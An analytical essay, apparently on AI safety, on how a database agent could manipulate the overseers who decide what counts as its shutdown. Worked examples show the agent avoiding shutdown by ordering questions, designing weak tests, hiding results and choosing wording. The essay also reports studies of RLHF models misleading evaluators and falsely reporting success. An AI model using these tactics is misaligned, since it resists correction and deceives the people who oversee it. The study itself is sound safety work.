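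In the third row, each parent is equally likely to say "banker", so the agent has no favourite answer to pursue and asks the father because he is closer. Half the time the parents disagree, and the agent then pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3, which lowers the true average to 2.45. Similarly, an agent with no stake in Case X might ask the on-call engineer, who replies within a minute, instead of the person responsible for the definition, who replies the next day. Operators who discover that their agent has the wrong definition therefore can't conclude that it was steering them.

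All of these figures can be calculated by hand from the layout. In training, an ordinary learning algorithm found the policies without anyone rewarding it for dodging or choosing questions. The parents never change their minds and the agent cannot persuade them, so the losses come entirely from whether and whom it asks.

### Paying for the right answer

The agent loses 0.4 reward by detouring to the mother, whichever career is correct, because going straight to the money is better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this relative to another if its best possible outcome is worse than the other policy's worst under every reward function the agent might learn.

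They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a sacrifice when it follows its best policy. If the process is riggable, there is always some relabelling of the reward functions under which the best policy does make one. A relabelling keeps the learning rule the same but attaches different goals to the answers. So a riggable learning rule doesn't by itself prevent the sacrifice, and whether an agent makes one depends on the goals it actually has.

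Their simplest example adds a penalty of 1, under both reward functions, for asking the mother. The child knows that she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. But the 9 is measured by the banker function and the 1 by the doctor function, and asking the mother is the worse choice under either function alone.

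Suppose the operators have paused five of the database agent's instances, and the other seven must sit idle until somebody decides whether the pause is a shutdown request. Carrying on is worth 4 and shutting down is worth 0. The on-call engineer would say today that the pause is a request. The operations manager, who is back on Thursday, would say it isn't, and the idle days reduce the value by 1 under either definition. The agent waits for Thursday, because 4 − 1 = 3 is more than 0. Resuming work immediately would have been better than waiting and then resuming, whichever definition is right, but the agent's rule doesn't let it count that work as legitimate until somebody has said it is.

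Unriggable processes avoid sure losses like this one, but the agent can still manipulate them. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays chess as white or black, and it is given a reward function that favours a win for that side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function is equally likely with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

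The shutdown equivalent is an agent that can't change how often pauses count as requests but can change which ones do. Suppose half of all pauses fall in busy weeks, when carrying on is worth 8 to the agent, and half in quiet weeks, when it is worth 2. One overseer treats a pause as a request only in busy weeks, when a half-running agent could do the most damage, and another only in quiet weeks, when stopping does little harm. If the agent has to choose an overseer before it knows which kind of week is coming, its expected value is 1 with the first and 4 with the second. Both overseers count exactly half of the pauses as requests, so an audit that only counted verdicts would not detect a problem.

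An uninfluenceable process doesn't guarantee a good goal either. In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong describes a robot that can ask either an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash, and the infant answers at random. "Ask the adult" is uninfluenceable, but so are "ask the infant" and "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite". The engineers' original definition, "stop signal sent to process P", was also uninfluenceable, and it became useless when process P ended. A reader's comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the 2020 paper, adds that a fixed goal can give an agent reasons to interfere with people. If the goal is always to make the teacher smile, no action can change that goal, but the agent has a strong reason to drug the teacher.

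Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Asking about Case X is deliberately this kind of process, because the company wants to be able to settle things it didn't foresee. *Reward function learning* suggests accepting a little rigging in return for other advantages, and trying to measure and control that rigging, which seems the realistic aim here.

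### Whether to ask at all

How much the agent gains by keeping quiet depends on what happens when nobody has answered. Suppose the pause in Case X has just begun, and the agent puts the chance that the overseer will say "request" at 0.6. Asking is worth

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 4 = 1.6.$$

Under a conservative default, the agent shuts down if it doesn't ask, which is worth 0 to it, so it asks. Under a permissive default, it may carry on until somebody objects, so staying silent is worth 4 and it doesn't ask.

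The gridworld used a mixed default, with half the weight on each goal. If the database agent used the same default and received a penalty $L$ for carrying on through a genuine request, then saying nothing and carrying on would be worth $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 4 - \tfrac{1}{2}L$. That is more than 1.6 whenever $L$ is below 0.8. An agent that is unsure of its goal may prefer to stay unsure, so uncertainty alone doesn't make it consult anybody.

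A conservative default gets the plain maximiser to ask, but gives it no incentive to get a true answer. If $q$ is the chance of hearing "request", asking is worth $4(1-q)$. Anything that lowers $q$ from 0.6 to 0.3, such as a more sympathetic overseer or a more soothing description, raises that value from 1.6 to 2.8. Asking repeatedly raises it further. If one "not a request" is enough and three overseers answer independently, each with $q = 0.6$, the chance that all three say "request" is $0.6^3 = 0.216$, so asking them all is worth about 3.1. The child in the example can't ask again, because the first answer is final.

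The default also has the opposite effect on the utility-indifferent agent, which receives a compensating 10 when a pause counts as a request:

| Design | Silence, conservative default | Silence, permissive default | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain maximiser | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Utility indifference | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |

With a conservative default, this agent shuts down at every maintenance pause and never asks whether it should. With a permissive default, it asks, and does better if the answer is "request". Builders who choose the default without considering the shutdown payoff could easily get the behaviour they were trying to avoid.

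Completion questions follow the same pattern as the plain maximiser's questions, but the agent has less to gain or lose. In the earlier example, a complete shutdown was worth 1 and the agent had a 90% chance of stopping all its delegated jobs. If those jobs count as part of the agent until somebody rules otherwise, not asking about Case Y is worth 0.9, and asking can only raise that value. If stopping the twelve instances is enough by default, not asking is already worth 1, and asking can only lower that value.

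Builders can also create a permissive default by accident, through a rule about when an answer counts. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that has to learn whether people want cake or death from two guards, one who lies and one who tells the truth. If the AI must ask a guard at random and accept the reply, it has a proper learning process, though perhaps not one that learns the right thing. A rule that looks more sensible requires the AI to work out which guard is truthful and accept that guard's answer once it is certain. But if the truthful guard seems likely to say "cake", and death is easier to provide, the AI does better if it never becomes certain which guard is truthful.

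"Consult whoever has authority over shutdown" is the same sort of instruction. An agent that dislikes the likely ruling could keep investigating who has the authority. A conservative default helps because the agent would have to stay shut down while it investigated.

### Which cases to ask about

An agent that does ask still chooses which examples to ask about. Arbital illustrates the problem with an old machine learning fable. Somebody trains a neural network to detect tanks in photographs, but all the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the others on cloudy days, so the network learns to recognise brightness. If it could then ask a user about borderline cases, it would generate patches of random pixels at medium brightness, because those are the cases it finds hardest to classify. The user, unaware of what the network had learned, would truthfully label them all "not a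 tank", and the network would learn that tanks have to be very bright.

Something similar could happen with shutdown requests. Suppose every real request so far came at night and every maintenance pause came during the day, and the agent has learned that requests are things that happen at night. It asks about a routine pause at six in the evening, another at seven and another at eight. The overseer says "not a request" each time, and the agent moves its boundary towards midnight. The useful question would be about a full stop ordered at noon. Arbital presents this as an honest mistake, but an agent that wanted a narrow definition could choose the evening pauses deliberately, and each question would look reasonable. (A run of selected cases may also change the overseer's own idea of a request, which is a matter for experiments on people.)

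Requiring the agent to show only genuine cases wouldn't necessarily help. In *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, Bird and Frug (2025) analyse a decision-maker who sees the world only through an intermediary's reports. The intermediary can report only verifiable evidence, but under some conditions it can still distort what the decision-maker learns in the long run. Bird and Frug also identify a condition that rules this out.

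In the discussion of *Reward function learning*, a reader proposed that the agent ask whatever would be most informative. Armstrong replied that this could reward the worst questions. If some series of questions would probably end with the conclusion that a person wants to be lobotomised and kept in drugged bliss, the answers would be hugely informative, so the AI would have a reason to look for that series. The reader answered that a predictable reply carries no information. An AI that respects conservation of expected evidence could never expect a series of questions to shift its estimate, on average, in a known direction. Armstrong pointed out that this is the definition of an unriggable process.

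Armstrong and the reader disagreed about whether human answers can supply such a process. In Armstrong's view, when an AI asks people about their preferences, the AI learns something, the people learn something about themselves, and they form new preferences. This last effect is necessary, because human preferences are too incomplete to use as they stand, but it also gives the AI a way to manipulate people. The reader thought it enough to design the AI so that it doesn't anticipate the effect of its questions. That might work for an overseer who already has a settled opinion about whether maintenance pauses count as shutdown, but one who has never considered them forms an answer only when the agent asks. A competent agent would then have to be prevented from noticing how its question affects the answer.

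An agent can also include the answer in its question. In Armstrong's *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot guards the private part of a forum. Its builders reward it for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it judges by whether they know the password. At first it only checks what people type. Then the builders let it send a message asking for the password, and the process is still unriggable, because the message doesn't affect who knows the password. But if the bot can send any message, it gets the most reward by telling every user the password, asking for it and letting them in.

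The database agent could do the same with "Please reply MAINTENANCE to confirm that this is not a shutdown request". One commenter on the post rightly objects that the real fault is the measure, because knowing a password is a poor stand-in for having permission. An overseer's reply is also a stand-in for what the operators want. But the password measure worked tolerably until the bot could write its own messages. Limiting the database agent to fixed messages would help less than limiting the bot, because even a fixed message could influence an overseer who had not yet formed a view.

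### In what order

Suppose the company refers Case Y to three overseers, who vote on three statements.

| | $p$: the delegated jobs act for the agent | If $p$, then $q$ | $q$: the agent is not shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Overseer B | yes | no | no |
| Overseer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's view is coherent. B thinks that an agent can be shut down while something still acts on its behalf, and C thinks that the jobs are independent programs. But a majority accepts $p$, a majority accepts that $p$ implies $q$, and a majority rejects $q$.

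Earlier rulings should bind later ones if the agent is to have a stable definition of shutdown. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2004) analyses decisions made in this way. If the overseers vote on $p$, then on the conditional, then on $q$, their first two rulings commit them to "not shut down", although two of the three disagree. If they vote on $q$ first, they rule that the agent is shut down, and the majority view on one of the other statements is overridden. With these votes, the majority is always overridden on whichever statement comes last. An agent that wants the lenient answer, "shut down", can therefore get it with any of the four orders, out of six, in which $q$ isn't last.

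The agent can also choose what the overseers give up. If it asks about $p$ second, they end up holding that the jobs act for the agent but needn't stop. If it asks about the conditional second, they have to deny that the jobs act for the agent, which could help the agent avoid responsibility for decisions such as buying so much storage.

In one of List's examples, a government of three unanimously opposes a tax increase, while different majorities favour more spending on education, health care and defence. They all accept that doing all three would require higher taxes. If they vote on tax first, the last spending item fails. If they vote on spending first, they have to pass a tax increase they all oppose.

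List proves that taking statements in two different orders can produce opposite rulings on one of them exactly when the group's initial views contain a conflict that bears on that statement. If a method of combining votes statement by statement treats everyone equally, always reaches a ruling and allows people any consistent set of views, it can't guarantee that order won't matter. The overseers may also be tempted to misstate their view of an early statement to get the ruling they want on a later one they care about more.

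Three things could stop the order of questions from mattering, but each has a limitation. With three statements, List's supermajority rule requires more than two thirds of the votes, so three overseers would have to be unanimous. They don't all agree on anything in the table, so the default would decide Case Y. Giving one overseer the final say would also work if that person was consistent, but somebody would have to choose the overseer, and it should preferably not be the agent. Order also stops mattering if the overseers differ only in how cautious they are, because the majority then always agrees with the overseer in the middle.

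The agent may not need to arrange the statements if it can leave some out. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines the chair of a central bank who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise and knows that most members disagree. The chair replaces that statement on the agenda with two others, that the economy will grow and that growth would bring inflation. Each gets a majority, and together they imply that prices will rise. The votes follow the same pattern as the overseers' votes on Case Y. Asked only about $p$ and the conditional, the overseers would be committed to "not shut down". Asked only about $q$, they would say that the agent is shut down. So the database agent can manipulate the result by asking only "Am I shut down now?", a plain question that nobody would find suspicious.

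Dietrich shows that changing the agenda can reverse rulings under almost any voting rule. If an agenda contains more than one issue, the only rules that prevent all such reversals, of stated or implied rulings, are those that follow one person's views (dictatorships) or ignore the votes altogether. A weaker standard protects only stated rulings and implied ones that everybody supports. Even under that standard, for almost every agenda, a rule that respects unanimous votes has to be a dictatorship.

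The main exception is a nested agenda, in which each statement implies the next, such as "pausing three instances is a request", "pausing four is a request" and so on. Majority voting works for such an agenda. But these statements leave out the delegated jobs, so the agenda that is hardest to manipulate may concern the wrong thing.

Dietrich's results are about opportunities, and they assume that each person's judgement of a statement stays the same whatever else is on the agenda. List's model also covers a single person who has never thought a subject through. In his example, someone is inclined to agree that young people should be free to plan their lives after school, and that this freedom would rule out compulsory national service. They are also inclined to agree that national service reduces youth crime, and that this would justify it. Whether they end up for or against national service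 depends on which pair they consider first. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) applies the model to framing effects, treating them as decisions in which a person considers several "background" propositions and a "target".

An overseer could be just as divided about Case X. If the agent starts by asking whether operators should be able to patch machines without losing the service, and whether that means a pause isn't a request, the overseer says yes to both and so decides that the pause in Case X isn't a request. If the agent starts instead by asking whether it must obey every stop signal, and whether a pause is a stop signal, the same overseer says yes to both and so decides the opposite. A careful person might notice the conflict and take back an earlier answer, which List's rule doesn't allow. List leaves how often individuals hold such inconsistent views as an empirical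 question.

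## How far can wording, examples and selected facts change people's answers?

The agent can steer even an overseer who reasons perfectly, knows what the agent wants and never hears a false statement. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The prosecutor must report all findings honestly but chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. The paper's numbers apply directly to Case Y.

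### Steering a careful overseer

Suppose operators have asked the agent to shut down, and its twelve instances are about to stop. The overseer counts the agent as shut down if it will no longer influence anything through the jobs it delegated. The overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that this influence will have ended, and will rule "shut down" if that estimate reaches 50%. Without more information, the overseer will always rule "not shut down", but with a test that always revealed the truth, the overseer would rule "shut down" 30% of the time.

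The agent can do better with a less informative test. Say it proposes to watch the delegated jobs for one hour and report whether any of them acts on its instructions. If its influence has ended, the hour is always quiet. If not, the hour may still be quiet, because the storage-buying script does nothing until a disk fills up. The agent picks an hour for which the chance of this is 3/7, and the overseer knows that too. The total chance of a quiet hour is

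$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6.$$

After a quiet hour, the probability that the influence has ended is $0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5$, which is just enough for the overseer to rule "shut down". The overseer therefore makes that ruling 60% of the time, despite knowing that the influence has ended only 30% of the time.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, doesn't prevent this. It requires only that the overseer's possible beliefs after the test average out to the belief before it, and they do, since $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. If the jobs act during the hour, the overseer becomes certain that the influence continues, but the agent loses nothing, because the ruling would have been "not shut down" without the test too.

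The test doesn't make the overseer right more often. Always ruling "not shut down" is right 70% of the time. With the test, the overseer is right whenever the jobs act (40% of the time) and after half of the quiet hours (another 30%), which also comes to 70%. The test only changes the kind of mistake, from sometimes treating a finished agent as unfinished to sometimes treating an unfinished agent as finished.

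An overseer who considers the second mistake worse should require a probability above 50% before answering "shut down", which is a strong defence. If the overseer requires a probability of at least $t$ and reaches it with probability $p$, the average belief is at least $p \times t$. The average has to be 0.3, so $p$ can't exceed $0.3/t$.

| Probability the overseer requires | Highest chance of "shut down" | Chance of wrongly ruling "shut down" |
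|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 75% | 40% | 10% |
| 90% | 33% | 3% |
| certainty | 30% | 0% |

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender (here, the agent) can gain only if the receiver isn't already going to do what the sender wants. So if people would by default count stopping the twelve instances as shutdown, the agent again does best by staying silent.

### When the agent can hide or invent results

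The 60% figure depends on the agent choosing its test in advance and being unable to hide or alter the result. Case Y nearly meets this condition by itself. The agent has to set up the test before its last instance stops, and afterwards no instance remains to suppress the result, unless the agent has delegated that job too. In Case X, the agent is still running when the results come in, so it may be able to hide or alter them.

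If the agent can claim anything it likes without penalty, the overseer learns nothing from its claims, because it would report a quiet hour whether or not there was one. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) gives this result for the courtroom version, in which the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits. The database agent would likewise get "shut down" 0% of the time. So an agent that can't lie has more influence over a careful overseer than one that can. If builders guaranteed that every report was true, they would raise the agent's chance of a favourable ruling from 0% to as much as 60%. The guarantee wouldn't stop the agent from steering the overseer, but builders would still want it, because without it the overseer couldn't learn anything from the agent.

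Third, the agent may be able to hide results but not fake them. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that hiding results makes no difference if the overseer knows which test the agent chose, since the overseer can then treat silence as bad news. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, remove even that condition. Their sender runs tests in private and discloses whichever results it likes, and the receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run. One of their examples is a drug company that submits only some of its trials.

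In Case Y, suppose the agent has time to watch the jobs for either one hour or two, with equal probability, and the overseer never learns which. The agent watches for as long as it can and reports a single quiet hour if it has one. An overseer who expects this will discount the evidence, so the agent has to choose hours when the jobs are less likely to be quiet. If its influence continues, the chance that any one hour is quiet has to fall from 43% to about 32%. Averaged over the two possibilities, the agent can still report a quiet hour in 3/7 of the cases where its influence continues, and the overseer still rules "shut down" 60% of the time.

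Arieli and Stewart prove that, under two conditions, a sender can do as well this way as with full commitment. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have some response that the sender never prefers to the ones it is aiming for. "Not shut down" is such a response. The theorem shows that such an equilibrium exists, but it doesn't show that real agents and overseers would reach it.

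*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment comparing rules under which information was and wasn't verifiable. Participants reacted to commitment in the directions the theory predicts, but not all of them by the predicted amounts. Some human senders failed to take commitment into account, and revealed too much when the information was verifiable and too little when it wasn't. A capable AI agent might not make these mistakes.

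Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a larger gain, so 60% is the ceiling for an overseer who starts at 30% and reasons correctly. Real overseers may reason less well, and their idea of what "shut down" means may change while they are judging.

### A run of examples can move the boundary

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested whether a concept changes when examples of it become rare. They showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots each, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50% for one group and fell to 6% for the other after the first few hundred dots. The second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. In another study, with 22 students, blue dots became more common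 and the students' concept of blue narrowed.

Of their seven studies, the one closest to an overseer's work was about research ethics. The researchers had 84 students act as members of a review board and approve or reject 240 short proposals. In one group, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and those students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones, such as giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching. The group that saw a constant mix of proposals showed no such change.

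This experiment tests the effect of the choice of cases, with the wording held constant and no explanation offered. If the effect carried over to Case X, an agent that wanted maintenance pauses to count as requests could ask about them among many events that clearly aren't requests. An agent that didn't want them to count could first ask about a long series of clear shutdown orders. The effect can also work against an agent, because a long enough run of harmless evening pauses, like the one described earlier, might make the overseer more willing to call the next one a request.

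Trying to be consistent didn't prevent the effect. Telling 39 students whether blue dots would become rarer didn't remove it either. In a further study with 91 students, the researchers told some to judge the same dot the same way throughout. They gave others the same instruction and offered them $10 if they were among the five most consistent. The paper used a statistical measure of how much more the boundary moved in each group than in a group with a constant mix of dots. The scores were 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the prize offer. The instruction and prize offer together therefore reduced the effect by about 30%, while the instruction alone seems to have increased it.

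This finding may not apply to all overseers. The students judged hundreds of dots in one sitting and saw each one for half a second. An overseer who rules on a handful of pauses a year and can consult previous rulings is in a very different position. Someone who approves hundreds of the agent's actions a day would be a closer match.

The effect can also go the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) contrast the widening of concepts with a long line of research, mostly on visual search, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. That would make an overseer less likely to recognise an unusual shutdown request. The direction seems to depend on feedback. People who are told after each answer whether they were right become more reluctant to report a rare target, while concepts widen, if at all, when people get no feedback.

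*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested both effects on 21 medical professionals and 25 novices. Participants judged whether white blood cells in images were blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. After 120 images, the share of blast cells dropped from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to answer "blast", though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, the average thresholds moved slightly in the direction Levari and colleagues would predict, but neither group's change was statistically significant.

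So expertise reduced one effect, and the other did not appear. This is somewhat reassuring about trained overseers, though the groups were small and the drop to 20% was much milder than a drop to 6%. More experience within the profession did not seem to help. People who reviewed over 1,000 blood smears a year shifted with feedback, as did those who reviewed fewer than 500.

The larger difficulty is that the professionals were experts in the category they were judging, whereas a database engineer may know a lot about maintenance and still have no settled concept of a shutdown request. Lyu and colleagues observe that the widening effect is most reliable where no clear standard exists, as with the colour blue, and less consistent for tasks such as matching photographs of faces. Case X has no standard yet, because the agent is asking the overseer to create one, and nobody will tell the overseer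 afterwards if the answer was wrong.

### Machines trained to steer people

Levari and colleagues changed the mix of cases according to a fixed schedule. An agent could instead learn which sequence works best. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built systems that do this for three simple tasks. They trained a neural network to imitate people who had done a task without interference. Then they trained a second system, the adversary, to steer that network's choices, and tested it on new people.

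In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley face appeared when they won a cent. The adversary tried to make them prefer one square. Before each choice, it decided which squares would pay, but it had to give each square exactly 25 winning turns, so anyone who checked only the totals would have found the two treated equally. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. Simulations showed that the adversary tended to place the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so people rarely saw them.

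In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it received no information about how the person was doing. The 139 participants who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 turns, modestly more than the 9.5 made when the order was random.

Training on human data made the adversary much more effective. Against the imitation of human players in the first task, it got its preferred choice about 76% of the time, compared with 58% for an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm. The database agent's two years of tickets and emails are a comparable source of data, although an overseer's rulings are far fewer and more varied than choices between squares.

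The third task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to send back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut repayments once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. A second adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap, so the same method can also steer people towards a fair result.

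The people in the trust game were playing for cents, with no reason to suspect an opponent and no chance to discuss what they were doing, whereas overseers can stop and think. The game is still a useful warning about Case Y. An overseer who has found the agent's questions fair for two years has good reason to trust the next one. But Case Y may be the last question the agent ever asks, in which case it no longer needs anyone's trust.

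### The same facts in different words

None of these experiments tests wording. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, a careful overseer gives the same answer to any two questions that convey the same facts, however they are worded. But some changes in wording also change which facts the overseer learns. An overseer who reads "routine maintenance on a few instances" learns why the operators paused them, while one who reads "operators halting nearly half of the system" learns how many they paused. An overseer who already knew both facts would learn nothing new from either description.

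Real people also respond to changes in wording that leave the facts the same. In the textbook example, they tend to choose differently between two public health programmes depending on whether they read how many people will live or how many will die. Earlier questions can influence later answers too. For this reason, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a study of AI advice, put other questions between people's first statement of their beliefs and the conversation meant to change them. There is no figure for how much either effect would sway an engineer ruling on Case X. The earlier calculation for a loaded wording used invented numbers, but a much smaller effect would still give the agent some incentive to use it.

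### Advice from an AI with a hidden aim

An agent has more opportunity to manipulate an overseer when it explains something than when it asks a single question, because it can adapt to the overseer's replies. Smith and colleagues had 488 American adults ask a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic, such as managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed it to steer people towards a harmful aim, for example risky investments. It could use tactics such as flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority, but at most one per reply, and it backed off when somebody resisted. Each person sent seven to ten messages. Before and after the conversation, they rated how true they thought a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100.

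Among the 250 people who received no warning, beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim. During the conversation, the other 238 saw notices that named the tactics and hidden motives, and their beliefs moved by 3.3 points. After allowing for differences between topics, the gap was about 12 points, or half a standard deviation by the paper's measure.

The 12-point gap is more trustworthy than the 15.3-point figure. Smith and colleagues chose statements that had produced large shifts in earlier research, and offered people the topics they had rated lowest for belief and confidence. Very low ratings tend to rise a little when people give them again, whatever happens in between. No group talked to an honest chatbot, so part of the 15.3 points could also come from simply discussing the topic. These features can't easily explain the 12-point gap, because both groups in the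 study shared them.

The study combines wording, selected facts and emotional pressure, so its results don't show how much each contributed. It is still the closest of these experiments to an agent explaining delegated jobs. An overseer in Case Y would probably also start with a weak opinion and depend on the AI for information. But unlike the participants, who were not trained overseers, the overseer could read the logs, ask a colleague and take a day to decide, and would be ruling on a technical question as part of a job.

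People's confidence in their ratings also rose by about 11 points in both groups. Those whose ratings had moved far towards the chatbot's aim gained as much confidence, on average, as those whose ratings had barely moved. A company therefore couldn't detect steering by asking its overseers how sure they were.

### When warnings help

The warnings in the chatbot study worked much better than those in the coloured-dot study. Levari and colleagues told people that blue dots would become rarer, but not that this would change what they called blue. Smith and colleagues' warnings to chatbot users highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and described the motive behind it. Those details came from the chatbot's hidden plan, which an overseer normally wouldn't have.

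A general warning that the agent prefers the ruling "shut down" would not change the 60% in Case Y, because that calculation already assumes that the overseer knows this. The warning might help an overseer who would otherwise take the agent for a neutral adviser. In planning their study, Smith and colleagues relied on a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) in which forewarning people, or preparing them in advance to resist, increased their resistance to persuasion by roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. They also cite research in which disclosure backfired because people gave biased advice too much weight or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

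People who had been given specific warnings still continued the conversation without any resistance in about 40% of their messages, and they questioned the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in twenty. Those who went along more often also tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim, but this is only a correlation, and people who already agreed with the chatbot would have had less reason to resist. The warnings lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions more than they lowered people's stated willingness to act on its advice.

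A moderate shift in belief could matter a great deal if the agent also chose the test. Suppose an explanation raised the Case Y overseer's belief by 15.3 points, from 30% to 45.3%, while the true chance stayed at 30%. The agent could then use a much weaker test, one that gives a quiet hour 83% of the time even if its influence continues. A quiet hour would still raise the overseer's belief to 50%, enough to rule "shut down", and the overseer would do so about 88% of the time. If the overseer required 90%, the agent would need a stronger test, and the overseer would rule "shut down" only about 36% of the time, compared with 33% before the explanation.

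## Have AI systems influenced the people who train or correct them?

Smith and colleagues instructed their chatbot to steer people, and Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary to do so. Nobody would give the database agent such an instruction, but it might influence its overseers anyway. Training on human feedback could have taught it to win approval it hasn't earned. It could distort an answer unintentionally by asking carelessly. It could also influence people deliberately to avoid being shut down, if models like it act to avoid shutdown. Researchers have studied these possibilities separately, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

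### Training on approval

Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of the chatbot's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the chatbot learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the chatbot can raise its score by producing similar wrong answers.

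Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a model can learn to mislead the people who judge its work when nobody is trying to make it misleading. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten minutes per program.

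| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

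The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. In the first row, the readers ended up wrong more than half the time.

The programming task helps to explain why. In a pilot study, people had checked programs mainly by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, its incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, which made evaluators rely more on their tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those the model wrote before training, so they weren't making less effort. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

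This is good evidence, because the people were real and the training was ordinary. The models were small and the time limits tight, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. The result is also hard to apply to Case X, which has no right answer until somebody decides on one. Wen and colleagues could measure the gap between approval and correctness because both of their tasks had right answers. In Case X, a company could see approval of its agent's suggestions rise and have no measure of correctness to compare it with.

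*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines a more direct route, in which a model learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The researchers started with a safety-trained model, then repeatedly collected conversations and ratings and trained the model on them. Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful ways to get good ratings.

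In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user who couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Users tended to rate the model lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. An agent that reports on its own shutdown is in a similar position, because the overseer can't easily see the jobs it has delegated and would rather hear that everything has stopped than that some jobs may still be running.

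In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from background information and behaved properly with everyone else. After this training, it scored about the same as before on general tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The researchers also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lying, but the model became more likely to talk users out of the trip, which was harder to detect.

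The simulated users were designed to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it. The database agent has information about its overseers, but it would learn from their replies only if the company trained it on them. If the company runs the model without further training, any habit of seeking approval would have to come from earlier training with other people. The incentive in the Case X calculations doesn't depend on such a habit, because it comes from planning.

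### Sycophancy since 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that agreed with users too readily. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) recounts the episode and tests six models from around that time by having them judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. The models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when a user only asked whether they were sure, and 15% to 34% when the user asserted the opposite. In the second case, they gave up right answers about three times as often as wrong ones.

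Jittham's figures don't fit together well. The reported changes of mind imply that accuracy should have fallen by about 13 percentage points, but the reported fall is 6.3 points. Both figures indicate a fall, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size.

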